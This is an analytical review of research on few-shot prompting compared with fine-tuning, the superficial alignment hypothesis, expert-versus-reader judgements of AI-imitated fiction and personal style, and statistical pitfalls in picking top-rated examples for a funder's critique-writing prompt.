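Min and colleagues found that random labels did little harm in classification, but left open whether the same held for longer writing. Zhao and colleagues tested this by pairing each of URIAL's three answers with the wrong question. The questions in their version of the prompt cover renewable energy, a sum about selling clips, and how to deep-fry a turkey, so each answer was well written but didn't address its question. They also tried random answers from other examples, questions without answers, and answers without questions. The table gives the scores for first answers.

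| Examples in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.52 |
| Questions with correct answers | 6.95 | 6.99 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.94 |
| Questions only | 4.48 | 5.90 |
| Answers moved to the wrong question | 5.69 | 5.04 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.26 | 6.24 |
| Random answers, other categories | 3.73 | 4.13 |

Examples that paired questions with irrelevant answers were mostly worse than no examples, but answers alone worked almost as well as complete pairs. The most likely explanation is that the models gain mostly from seeing what good answers look like. An irrelevant answer after a question also suggests that the document is one in which answers don't address the questions. Random labels do less harm of this kind, perhaps because a wrong label still looks like a reply to the question.

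With six examples the difference was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 7.81 with correct answers and 2.13 with moved ones, on a scale that starts at 1. The exact figures may not be reliable, because MT-Bench is small and the ranking of the bad prompts is unstable. With three examples, random answers from other categories did worse than moved ones on both models. With six, they did better than moved ones on Llama-3.1-8B (4.36 versus 2.13) but much worse on Mistral-7B-v0.2 (1.50 versus 5.59). The general result still holds for both models, and it matters to the funder because a critique pasted beside the wrong proposal could do more harm than leaving it out.

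Examples generated by a model could work as well as handmade ones. Zhao and colleagues drew three at random from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 requests and answers that GPT-4-Turbo generated from random combinations of skills. Averaged over five random seeds, these triplets matched URIAL's three handmade examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and beat them on Llama-3.1-8B. Random triplets from Evol-Instruct, a lower-quality dataset, did worse than URIAL's examples. For everyday requests like these, the quality of the dataset seems to have mattered more than careful choice within it.

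### More examples, chosen examples and training

The context windows of these models had room for 50 to more than 200 examples. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, scores for first answers rose with the number of random SkillMix examples up to somewhere between 10 and 30, then levelled off. Beyond 100 examples, Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. Results were similar on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares answers to 805 requests with GPT-4-Turbo's. After correction for length, Llama-3.1-8B won 3.0% of comparisons with no examples, 11.6% with three, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty.

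Answers to follow-up questions got worse as examples were added, and became worse than the base model's answers without any examples. Every example had only one question and one answer, and the models may have copied that pattern too closely to handle a follow-up. Adding a second question and answer to each of URIAL's examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions from 5.31 to 6.44. The best two-turn prompt reached 6.71, still a full point below the tuned model. A funder who wants to question a model about its critique should therefore include an example in which the model answers a follow-up question about a critique.

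The same examples can also be used for fine-tuning, which means training a model further so that its weights change. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both models on between 3 and 4,000 SkillMix examples. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning gave nearly the same first-answer scores up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving with more. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to catch up. Fine-tuning gave clearly better second answers on both models, although its training data had no follow-up questions either.

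The two methods also affect a model differently. Zhao and colleagues had three versions of Mistral-7B-v0.2 predict the same 25 answers token by token. URIAL noticeably changed the probabilities only for the first few tokens, after which they almost matched the bare model's. Fine-tuning on as few as three examples changed them throughout. A prompt seems to shape how an answer begins, while training changes how the model continues at every point. That may be why trained models handled follow-up questions better, but nobody has tested the connection.

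Adding one to three examples chosen by trial did at least as well as adding many at random. Zhao and colleagues took 100 random SkillMix examples, added each in turn to URIAL's three, and ran all of MT-Bench each time. They kept the example that gave the highest score for first answers. Because each round took a lot of computing, they searched a smaller group for the fifth and sixth examples. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with the fourth example and to 7.81 with all six, closing about two thirds of the gap to the tuned model's 8.27. Most of the 100 candidates helped as a fourth example, so part of the gain came from having a fourth example at all, rather than from choosing the best one.

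Because the search picked examples by their score on the benchmark's own questions, that score is an unreliable measure of their quality. On AlpacaEval, a fairer check, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate rose from 7.3% to 8.6% when the fourth example was added, then slipped to 8.2%. Mistral-7B-v0.2's win rate fell from 8.2% to 7.5% with the fourth example, then rose to 8.6% with all six. In a further test, examples found with Mistral-7B-v0.2 sometimes helped and sometimes hurt two other base models.

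The examples did not help Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which was already tuned. It scored 7.92 on first answers with an empty prompt and 7.58 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues showed it the example questions without answers, it sometimes answered all of them, and its score fell to 4.29.

### How much of alignment is superficial?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, make a stronger case for the hypothesis than URIAL's scores do. Tuned models give much the same answer each time, and earlier researchers had worried that useful variety was being lost. To see what tuning removes, Lake and colleagues first had Llama-2-7B and its tuned version each answer 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones several times. On the contested questions, the base model mostly answered either yes or no, and could change sides from one sample to the next. The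 tuned model mostly presented both sides in one longer answer. This is the shift in the paper's title, from distributional pluralism, in which different views turn up across many samples, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views. On the open-ended questions, the content that appeared only in the base model's answers was usually not very helpful.

They then tried to prompt the base model into giving the tuned model's answers. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers have in common. URIAL's handwritten examples gave the weakest match. Using the tuned model's own answers as examples brought the base model closer, and choosing examples that resembled the question helped further. The best prompts reached a similarity of 0.33 on the open-ended questions, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers from the tuned model. On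 the contested questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

These prompts included a GPT-4 summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question, which an ordinary user would not have. Lake and colleagues also looked for the closest match among five samples. Their result is good evidence that a base model can produce such answers, but not that it would come up with their content on its own. The base model with URIAL alone scored 4.00 for helpfulness on the contested questions, compared with 4.78 for the tuned model.

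In a later paper, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its last layer alone, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. They trained that layer of Llama-2 base models to copy the tuned versions and left everything else unchanged. In their tests on a benchmark of harmful requests, URIAL cut Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 66% to 7%, and both the new last layer and full tuning cut it to zero. Fine-tuning on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples raised the rate to 84%. URIAL's prompt contains safety instructions, which probably explains much of the difference between URIAL and this fine-tuning.

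The results for maths were different. Llama-2-7B solved 3.7% of a set of school problems unaided, 4.9% with URIAL, 14.0% with the new last layer and 23.0% after full tuning. The 13-billion-weight model gained more from URIAL, rising from 6.6% to 17.7%, but its tuned version reached 32.4%. The model with the new last layer had learned the form of a worked solution. On a problem asking for the total cost of three kinds of pastry, it set out the steps as the tuned model did and calculated $204, $160 and $330 correctly, but then added them up to $894 instead of $694.

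*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar difference in fine-tuning. A handful of examples was enough to set a model's style, but results in maths and multi-step reasoning kept improving with more examples. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend the hypothesis by defining it in terms of information. Suppose that T is a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a base model. The complexity of the task for that model is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach the target:

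C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a base model is available. A prompt with examples, a set of training examples and a set of changed weights all count as programs, so all the earlier evidence can be compared by program length. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

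Some of these limits are low. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school maths problems. Unaided, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%. The best of the shortest programs were mostly prompts with examples. Reaching a base model's best performance took far longer programs, up to about 6 gigabytes of changed weights for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. After the developers' tuning, programs of about 10,000 bits were enough to reach nearly the best performance. Tuning also raised the best scores that any program reached, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 in maths, though that tuning had included training data for the same benchmark.

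These results make the hypothesis more precise, but they also change what it claims. A short program can change more than style, as the rise from under 30% to 72% in maths shows. The count also leaves out the work of finding the program, which is most of the funder's cost. Zhou and colleagues originally claimed that later training teaches little beyond format. That claim fits the evidence on tone, layout and refusals, but it fits poorly with the results on maths and follow-up questions, where tuned models kept a clear lead over base models given a few good examples.

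## Do examples of expert work produce expert-quality work?

Writing like an expert is harder than sounding like a helpful assistant. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a large test of expert writing in fiction, which compared three language models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes.

### Imitating fifty authors

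The writers and the models both had to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. They worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, whose events the new passage had to cover. In the summary for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, a character at a dinner party, emboldened by white wine, speaks bluntly about race to the liberal guests. Five doctoral students in English literature chose the excerpts and wrote the style descriptions. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

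Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues paired each one with a passage from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and readers who did not know the source picked the better-written passage. In a separate comparison, readers also saw the original passage and picked the closer match in style. The same 28 writers served as the expert judges. Three of them judged each pair, and none judged their own work. Another 19 judgements per pair came from a pool of 516 college-educated general readers.

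The experts mostly preferred the human passages, with odds ratios of 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality. General readers had no clear preference on style (1.06) and preferred the models' writing for quality (1.82). Values below 1 favour the human writers and values above 1 favour the models, but the sizes are easy to misread. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI passage, the odds of choosing it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human passage are (1 − p)/p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

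odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The odds ratio here is the square of the odds that experts chose the AI passage, so a ratio of 0.13 means they chose it about 27% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues write of "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human work, but the experts chose the human passages less than three times as often as the AI ones. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage, which is easier to interpret than the odds ratio. Its last row covers a second experiment in which GPT-4o had further training.

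| Model | Style, experts | Style, general readers | Quality, experts | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32.0% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 38.0% | 54.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 16.7% | 45.5% | 19.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 74.1% | 80.3% | 57.8% | 69.9% |

The prompted models differed greatly in quality, which their average doesn't show. Experts chose Claude's passages for quality more than twice as often as those of the other two. The 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from 33% to 54%, so an even split with the human writers is possible, and it is doubtful that prompting always fell short of them on quality, even in this experiment. All three models date from 2024, and a model from 2026 might do much better with the same prompt.

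The experiment gave these models 20 excerpts, a style description and a summary together. It had no condition without examples, so it doesn't show how much the excerpts contributed.

### Training on the author's books

In the second experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the books of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They excluded the passage that the human writers had imitated from the training data. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one passage, which was compared with all three human imitations of that author.

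The experts reversed their preference and favoured the AI passages, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. General readers favoured the AI passages even more strongly, with odds ratios of 16.65 and 5.42. The experts' reversal was far clearer on style than on quality, where they chose the AI passages 58% of the time.

The comparison with prompting is less clear-cut than the reversal suggests. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author. Before readers saw them, GPT-4o corrected their grammar and any awkward or inconsistent wording, and the team generated a new passage when one left out part of the summary. GPT-4o was also the only one of the three models the team could fine-tune, and experts had given its prompted writing a low score for quality. Its share rose from 19% to 58%, but the gap between prompted Claude and fine-tuned GPT-4o was only about 15 percentage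 points, and those two figures come from different sets of authors.

Fine-tuning also used far more of each author's writing, on average 583 times as many tokens, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment. But among the fine-tuned models, the amount of text explained almost none of the variation in readers' preferences. Tony Tulathimutte was the only author whose style the human writers captured better than the AI, which readers chose just 18% of the time. He had published only two books, but models fine-tuned on other authors with little text did well.

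These results don't show whether fine-tuning on 100 critiques would work for the funder. At 500 words each, the critiques would total 50,000 words, about the length of a short novel, and come from a hundred different reviewers, whereas every model in the experiment was trained on at least two books by one person.

The human competition was also weaker than the term "expert writers" may suggest. The writers were talented but early in their careers, and they were imitating another author for a modest fee. Readers never had to choose between a model's writing and Han Kang's own because, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain, they might have recognised the original or found it online.

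### Clichés and AI detectors

Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that experts preferred the fine-tuned passages because fine-tuning removed the habits that make AI prose recognisable, and they looked especially at clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, and the team kept those that two of the researchers independently judged to be clichés. Cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to these phrases, accounted for 16.4% of the relationship between Pangram's scores and experts' choices in the prompted condition. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

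The explanation is plausible, but the detector analysis adds little support for it. In the prompted condition, human passages nearly always scored close to 0 and AI passages close to 1, so the score was almost equivalent to a label for whether a human or a model had written the passage. Moving from a score of 0 to 1 changed the log odds of an expert's choice on quality by −2.01, almost the same as the change of −2.02 from moving from a human writer to a model. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged about one passage in 30, which leaves very little variation from which to estimate any relationship. Clichés also explain less than 20% of the original relationship.

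The experts' written reasons are more convincing. In one passage by Tulathimutte, a man called Kant comes out as gay by email, expects a disaster and gets a few heart emojis. Prompted GPT-4o compared his possible subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks afterwards to an overcooked noodle, then ended by explaining the anticlimax. All three experts preferred Tulathimutte's version, and two objected that GPT-4o's ending repeated what the reader already knew. The fine-tuned model called the replies "a turbocharged Like button", and all three experts preferred its passage to Tulathimutte's.

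Poor style may also have lowered the experts' opinion of the writing's quality. Their choices on style and quality correlated at 0.64 when the models were prompted and at 0.39 after fine-tuning. For general readers, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45.

### Why the choice of judges matters

Judging the same prompted passages, experts would conclude that the models had failed, while general readers would conclude that they had done slightly better than trained writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who looked at the reasons each group gave, reused the same passages and expert judges with 131 general readers, so their results are not an independent replication. They also decided each pair by majority vote, which makes the figures more lopsided. Experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs when the models were prompted, but preferred the AI passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning.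 General readers preferred the AI passage in 56.0% of pairs with prompting and 68.9% after fine-tuning.

General readers tended to praise writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and more often pointed to particular lines, images or shifts in the narrator's perspective. One general reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. The two groups could also disagree about the same feature. An expert thought the internet slang in the fine-tuned Tulathimutte passage made Kant believable, while a general reader had to reread the passage and preferred the simpler language of the human-written one.

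The experts also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the prompted condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality for experts, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for general readers. One general reader's choice is therefore almost no help in predicting another's, and their preference for AI writing only appears across many judgements. The preference does seem to be real, since 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text in a *New York Times* quiz that the paper cites.

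The 28 experts' agreement doesn't prove them right, because they may share a taste as well as a skill. They had similar training and were judging imitations by people from the same programmes. In interviews with Chakrabarty and Dhillon, one compared the sameness of AI prose to the sameness that such programmes encourage. Some of the 21 writers interviewed began to doubt their own standards when they learned that they had preferred AI passages. One worried about having looked mainly for readability, which the general readers had rewarded.

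The funder faces the same choice of judges. Office staff might find the generated critiques clear and well organised and conclude that the examples worked, while the reviewers who wrote the examples might find them obvious or irrelevant. Using a model as the judge would introduce other biases. If the critiques are meant to replace expert reviews, experts in the field have to do at least some of the scoring.

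### Five examples compared with none

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can imitate ordinary people from a few samples of their writing. It used news articles, work emails, Reddit posts and blogs by 400 authors. For each text to be imitated, the model received a summary of the content and either no examples or five random examples by the same author, a comparison that the fiction experiment lacks. The prompts did not describe the author's style.

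Software did all the scoring. One program, trained on the authors' real writing, predicted who wrote each text. The table shows how often its top five predictions included the right author, for GPT-4o's imitations and for the authors' own texts.

| Kind of writing | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, five examples | Author's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 83.9% | 86.6% | 94.9% |
| Email | 28.6% | 59.7% | 79.8% |
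| Reddit | 18.8% | 27.1% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 17.2% | 39.4% | 95.5% |

Examples helped with every kind of writing, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o scored nearly as high on news without seeing any of the journalist's work, so its high score there is mostly not due to imitation. Wang and colleagues point out that the program also uses topic, and journalists tend to cover different subjects. The benefit was clearest for email, while for Reddit and blogs, five examples can miss much of a person's style. A second program, which decided whether two texts had the same author, matched only 19% of GPT-4o's blog imitations to the real post with examples, up from 8% without. For email, it matched 96%, up from 85%.

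GPTZero, an AI detector, gave different results. Five examples raised the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails that passed as human from 2% to 54%. GPT-4o's emails reached only 17%, and almost none of its writing of the other three kinds passed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector is tuned to recognise OpenAI's models. If so, its results may depend more on which company made the model than on the quality of the imitation.

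They then tried choosing the examples more carefully, using smaller sets of texts and averaging over three models. Examples on the same topic as the target made the imitations harder to attribute. The right author was among the top five guesses for 36% of emails, down from 69%, and for 22% of blog posts, down from 44%. They think this is because texts on one topic show too little of a writer's range. In contrast, Han's search for similar requests helped general assistants, so similarity may help a model work out what to say but not how a particular person would say it.

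Choosing examples of similar length to the target hardly changed attribution. For Reddit posts, it raised the share that passed as human from 11% to 52%, but lowered the share that a third program matched to the right author from 72% to 57%. That program compared word choice and sentence structure with each author's usual habits. Whether matching the length seems to help therefore depends on which measure is used. Varying the number of examples from two to ten made little difference to any of the three measures.

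### Other ways to convey a style

*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also found that five examples did worse than fine-tuning. The study tested two models with about 8 billion weights each on writing paper titles, news headlines and tweets as a particular author would. The score measured word overlap with what the author actually wrote. Averaged over the three tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 0.271 with five excerpts in the prompt and 0.321 after fine-tuning on the author's work. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.198 with the excerpts and 0.259 after fine-tuning. The difference was largest for paper titles and nearly disappeared for headlines.

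The paper's own method did better on average than either, with scores of 0.335 and 0.287. It calculates how the model's predictions differ from the words an author used, then uses that difference to adjust the token probabilities for a new request, without changing the weights. Two people compared its outputs with those of fine-tuned models and preferred its match to the author's style in 31 of 50 cases, but they did not judge the prompted outputs. The paper also tested prompting less strongly than the fiction experiment did. Zhang and colleagues used five excerpts and say they followed Chakrabarty and colleagues, who used 20.

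A good description may sometimes convey a style better than a sample. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, trained a program to turn the style of a text into written instructions, such as "use short, punchy words". On a measure of stylistic distance, models that followed these instructions came 26% closer to the style of human texts than models prompted with the texts themselves. This conflicts with the usual advice that examples convey what is hard to describe. But a program trained on 1.8 million texts wrote these descriptions, and a funder would have to write them by hand.

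### When the content is already supplied

In both the fiction and everyday-writing experiments, the model was given the content to write up, either the events of a passage or a summary of an email. The nearest equivalent for the funder would be to give the model a list of a proposal's flaws and ask it to write them up as an expert would. Neither experiment tested whether a model can find the flaws itself, which is the part that takes expertise.

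Wording is a large part of what readers value in fiction, so the experts' judgements there are some evidence of quality as well as form. A critique can more easily be well written but wrong. Critiques are also fairly structured, closer to a work email than to a personal blog, so five good ones may well be enough to convey the layout and tone. If so, the generated critiques would look convincing even when their objections were unsound, and a reader who judged mainly by clarity would have trouble telling which objections were sound.

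Lin, Hirota and colleagues' work on business proposals is closer to the funder's problem, because the model had to reproduce experts' judgements. A few examples scored by the same expert helped, but the small model's score still differed from the expert's nearly three times out of four.

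## Are the top-rated examples the best ones to show?

The funder has 100 rated critiques and room in the prompt for about five. Taking the five with the highest ratings seems natural, and it has advantages. The ratings already exist, so the choice requires no extra work, and apart from ties, anyone with the same ratings would choose the same five. The choice also fits the inference account of Xie and colleagues. If a model continues a text as the writer of the examples would, better critiques should lead it to write as a better writer would.

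Good examples generally beat bad ones, as Zhao and colleagues found with two datasets of different quality. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) reports a starker contrast for a model fine-tuned on planning problems. On five-step problems, the model's plans fell 3% to 5% short of the best possible result when the examples in its prompt showed optimal decisions, and about 20% short when they showed random ones. The difference was smaller on longer problems, where plans fell about 15% short with optimal examples and 20% short with random ones.

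The funder, however, is choosing between the five top-rated critiques and others that may be nearly as good. The top five are the right choice only if their ratings reflect real quality and the best answers make the best examples, and neither is a safe assumption.

### Why the top five look better than they are

A critique's rating depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, such as whether the rater was tired or had just read something terrible. Suppose that each rating R is the sum of a quality Q and an independent random error ε:

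R = Q + ε

The reliability of the ratings, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from quality. If μ is the average rating, and quality and error both follow normal distributions, a critique with rating r has an expected quality of

μ + ρ(r − μ)

Suppose the ratings of 100 critiques are normally distributed with a mean of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and half their variance is noise, so ρ is 0.5. The top five ratings will average about two standard deviations above the mean, or 90. The formula halves that 30-point lead, so the average quality of those five critiques is only about 75, and the other 15 points are luck. Even if every rater was honest and careful, picking the highest ratings favors critiques whose scores were raised by error.

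Choosing the top-rated critiques still works in this example, since a quality of 75 is well above the average of 60, but the 15-point gain is about half of what the ratings imply. Averaging several ratings of each critique would help, because independent errors partly cancel out. The table shows how much it would help under the same assumptions.

| Ratings per critique | Average rating of the top five | Average quality of the top five |
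|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 75 |
| 3 | 85 | 79 |
| 10 | 82 | 80 |
| Unlimited | 81 | 81 |

At Cooper and colleagues' rate for short texts, three ratings per critique would take 25 to 75 hours of expert time. Most of the possible improvement comes from those first extra ratings. The noise figure of one half is only illustrative. The funder can estimate the real figure by having two people rate the same critiques independently, because under this model the correlation between their scores is an estimate of ρ.

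Averaging more ratings doesn't remove errors that the raters share, such as a liking for long, polished critiques. Suppose quality accounts for half the variance in single ratings, a shared liking for polish for a quarter, and noise for the last quarter. The top five's 30-point lead would then consist of 15 points of quality, 7.5 of polish and 7.5 of noise. A model can also pick up polish from examples more easily than judgement, so its output could reflect the raters' tastes more reliably than the reviewers' skill.

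Ratings can closely follow length. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 short Persian literary texts on six qualities, including creativity, emotion and elaboration. The number of different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the", correlated at 0.67 with its elaboration rating. Elaboration is supposed to cover richness of vocabulary, so some of this correlation is legitimate. But choosing the texts rated most elaborate would mostly have meant choosing the longer ones. The elaboration ratings correlated at only 0.25 with the ratings for overall creativity, so which texts are "top-rated" also depends heavily on which rating is used.

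### Matching the request or covering the range

Many selection rules ignore ratings. One picks the examples most similar to each new request. One way to measure similarity is to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An older method, BM25, compares the words themselves and gives rare words more weight. For a proposal on malaria vaccines, either method would probably find critiques of earlier vaccine proposals, whose objections might apply again.

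Similarity helped Han's assistants but not Wang and colleagues' imitations of personal style. *Retrieval Augmented Generation based Large Language Models for Causality Mining* (2025) tested the detection of statements about cause and effect, and found that random examples did worse than examples retrieved for each request, however many examples were used. One retrieval method looked for examples with the same causal connectives as the request, which are a strong clue in this task.

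Random choice did better on a task closer to the funder's. For *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) collected passages from peer reviews that dismiss a paper for a superficial reason, for instance by calling its results unsurprising. They asked seven small open models to detect such passages and name the kind of shortcut. A fixed set of random examples did better than examples chosen for each passage by BM25, by embedding, or by a method that penalises examples it has already used. Two or three examples worked no better than one. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that the models learned the task's format from the examples, in which case almost any example would do. But the test had only 50 passages, so each one was worth two percentage points. Naming a flaw in a review is also easier than writing a good review.

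Another approach is to choose examples that differ from each other. A program can sort the pool into clusters of similar texts and take one from each, which avoids showing five critiques that all make the same point. Purkayastha and colleagues tried this method when picking worked examples for their human annotators, but found the shortest passages preferable.

Examples that cover the full range can also be the wrong choice if the difficulty lies at one end of it. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models to extract the parts of Wikipedia articles that were relevant to a query. They took the cases on which two models had done very badly and gave them to a third, GPT-4o-mini, with different sets of six examples. The difficulty in these cases was finding a short relevant passage in a long article, and the examples that showed this difficulty gave the highest precision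 (the share of the extracted text that was relevant). On the 2009 queries, precision was 0.34 with examples from queries where only a small share of each article was relevant, 0.23 with a balanced set and 0.16 with examples where that share was large. On the 2010 queries, it was 0.29, 0.23 and 0.13.

If reviewers tend to miss a single serious flaw in an otherwise strong proposal, this suggests including a critique that finds one among the funder's examples. A rating of the critique doesn't measure how hard the flaw was to find. The best set of examples may also depend on the model. In the main experiment by Saha and colleagues, a set of longer documents gave Llama-3.1-8B its highest recall and, in most cases, its highest precision when each query counted equally. GPT-4.1-mini had higher precision with either of the other two sets than with the longer documents.

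### Measuring what each example does

The funder could also stop guessing what makes a good example and measure the effect of each one. Chang and Jia (2023), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, did this for five classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They began with 1,000 examples per task and ran many prompts, each with three or four random examples, on a separate development set of 50 questions per label. They then gave each example i a score:

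score(i) = average accuracy of the prompts that contain example i

The study kept the 20 highest-scoring examples, with equal numbers for each label, and tested 50 random prompts made from those 20 on new questions. This method raised average accuracy from 65.2% to 72.4% for the base model GPT-J and from 63.8% to 72.0% for OPT-13B, an average gain of 7.7 percentage points. A variant used regression to estimate how much each example helped at each position in the prompt, and its average gain was 6.3 points. On two of the tasks, four chosen examples could do better than 16 or 24 random ones.

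These models are very old, but the results still show why a good answer may not be a good example. Chang and Jia also tried each example alone in a prompt and chose those with the highest accuracy. This improved on random choice by only about two points, so an example that works well alone may work less well alongside others. The main method's examples were neither unusually long nor more diverse than random ones.

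Another experiment paired each question with every possible answer, right or wrong, and scored the pairs in the same way. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, half of the highest-scoring examples had the wrong answer. An expert would have given those examples the lowest possible rating, but correcting their answers lowered GPT-J's average accuracy by 1.9 points and OPT-13B's by 0.4. On most of the other tasks, though, the highest-scoring examples had largely correct answers, and random examples worked better with correct answers than with random ones.

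Measuring the effect of each example is easy when a program can check the answers. Putting each of the funder's 100 critiques in 20 prompts of five would take 400 prompts. Trying each prompt on ten proposals would produce 4,000 new critiques, and experts would need between 333 and 1,000 hours to rate them at 5 to 15 minutes each. In practice the funder would have to use a model judge, so the chosen examples would be the ones that led to the critiques the judge scored highest.

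### Choosing a whole set

Since the value of an example depends on the others, it makes sense to compare whole sets, in different orders. The funder can't test nine billion prompts, but a greedy search needs only 490 trials. It tries each of the 100 critiques alone, keeps the best, tries each of the other 99 with it, and continues until it has five. Another 120 trials would cover every order of the final five. Zhao and colleagues added examples to their prompt in a similar way.

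The selection effect also applies here, because the search keeps whichever set had the best measured result. Suppose all 490 sets have a true accuracy of 70%, and the funder tests each on 100 questions. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the highest of 490 independent results would be about three standard errors too high, at 84%. Testing every set on the same questions makes the results less independent and the overstatement smaller, but the winning set still needs a test on new questions.

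In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing one set of 128 examples to use for all requests. The table gives average scores over nine datasets, whose tasks include judging sentiment, answering common-sense questions and turning requests into computer commands.

| Rule | Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
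|---|---|---|
| Random choice, averaged over five random seeds | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Examples with the most word overlap with the rest of the pool | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| Examples that individually point most strongly to the task | 51.0 | 41.8 |
| Examples spread over clusters of similar texts | 55.7 | 53.9 |
| Best of five random sets, as tested on a smaller model | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| Gradient matching | 58.9 | 58.1 |

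Two of these rules, like top-rated selection, score each example separately and take the highest scorers. Both did worse than random choice. One ranks examples by word overlap, which favours the most typical ones, and these are likely to resemble each other. The other uses a small model to estimate how strongly each example indicates the task. On two of the four classification datasets, it chose examples with a very lopsided mix of answers, which Zhang and colleagues think may have contributed to its poor results. That would fit Liu's finding that examples with a single label can make a model repeat it. It can't be the whole explanation, because the rule did worst on a dataset without such labels, where Qwen2.5-72B scored 5.2, compared with 45.3 for random examples.

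Gradient matching, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, treats choosing examples like choosing training data. It adds a few adjustable vectors to the input of a small model and trains them on the whole pool. For each example, it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example would push those vectors. It then looks for the set D whose average gradient G(D) is closest to that of the whole pool P:

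D* = the set D of n examples that minimises ‖G(P) − G(D)‖

The search adds examples one at a time and then tries up to 32 swaps. Because it scores every candidate by its effect on the set's average, an example that repeats what the set already contains is unlikely to be the best addition. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the rule to make the gradients as different as possible, performance could fall far below that of randomly chosen examples.

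The improvement over random choice was nearly five points on both models, but much of it came from MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Qwen2.5-72B's score on MNLI rose by 19 points. Without MNLI, the average improvement was 3.6 points for Llama3-70B and 3.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. On five commercial models, the improvement over all nine datasets was between 1.3 and 2.3 points. The best of five random sets beat the random average on only two of the five commercial models, so its advantage didn't carry over well from the small model used to find it.

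The funder couldn't copy this method unchanged. It took about four to five hours on up to eight specialised processors for pools of 50,000 examples, and even the smallest pool in the experiment had 600, compared with the funder's 100 critiques. Those pools also contained only correct answers, so it made sense to choose a set that resembled the whole pool. A set that represented all the funder's critiques would include some bad ones, so it would make more sense to discard those first and then choose a set that represents the rest.

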